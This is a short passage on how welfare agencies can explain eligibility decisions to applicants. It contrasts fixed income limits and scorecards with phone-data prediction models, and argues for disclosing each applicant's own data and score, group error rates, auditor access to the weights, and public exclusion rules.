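#### What applicants need to know

People cannot contest a decision effectively if they don't know the reason for it. A fixed rule is easy to explain. For example, SASSA could tell an applicant that R900 arrived in their account in May and that the limit is R624, and the applicant could reply that R600 of it was for a funeral. A scorecard is only slightly harder to explain, because an official can list the points for each answer.

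A phone model with about a thousand features is much harder to explain. Analysts can estimate which features raised a person's score, but telling subscribers that they used too many phone towers would not help them prove that they are poor. It is more useful to tell them that the model estimated their consumption from phone records, what the estimate was, and what evidence would overturn it.

The risk of cheating is a better argument for withholding a formula's exact weights than for withholding everything. An agency can show applicants their own data and score, publish error rates for each group, and let independent auditors inspect the weights. Rules that exclude people automatically, like Jordan's rule on newer cars, should be public in any case, so that families can judge whether applying is worth the cost of the trip.
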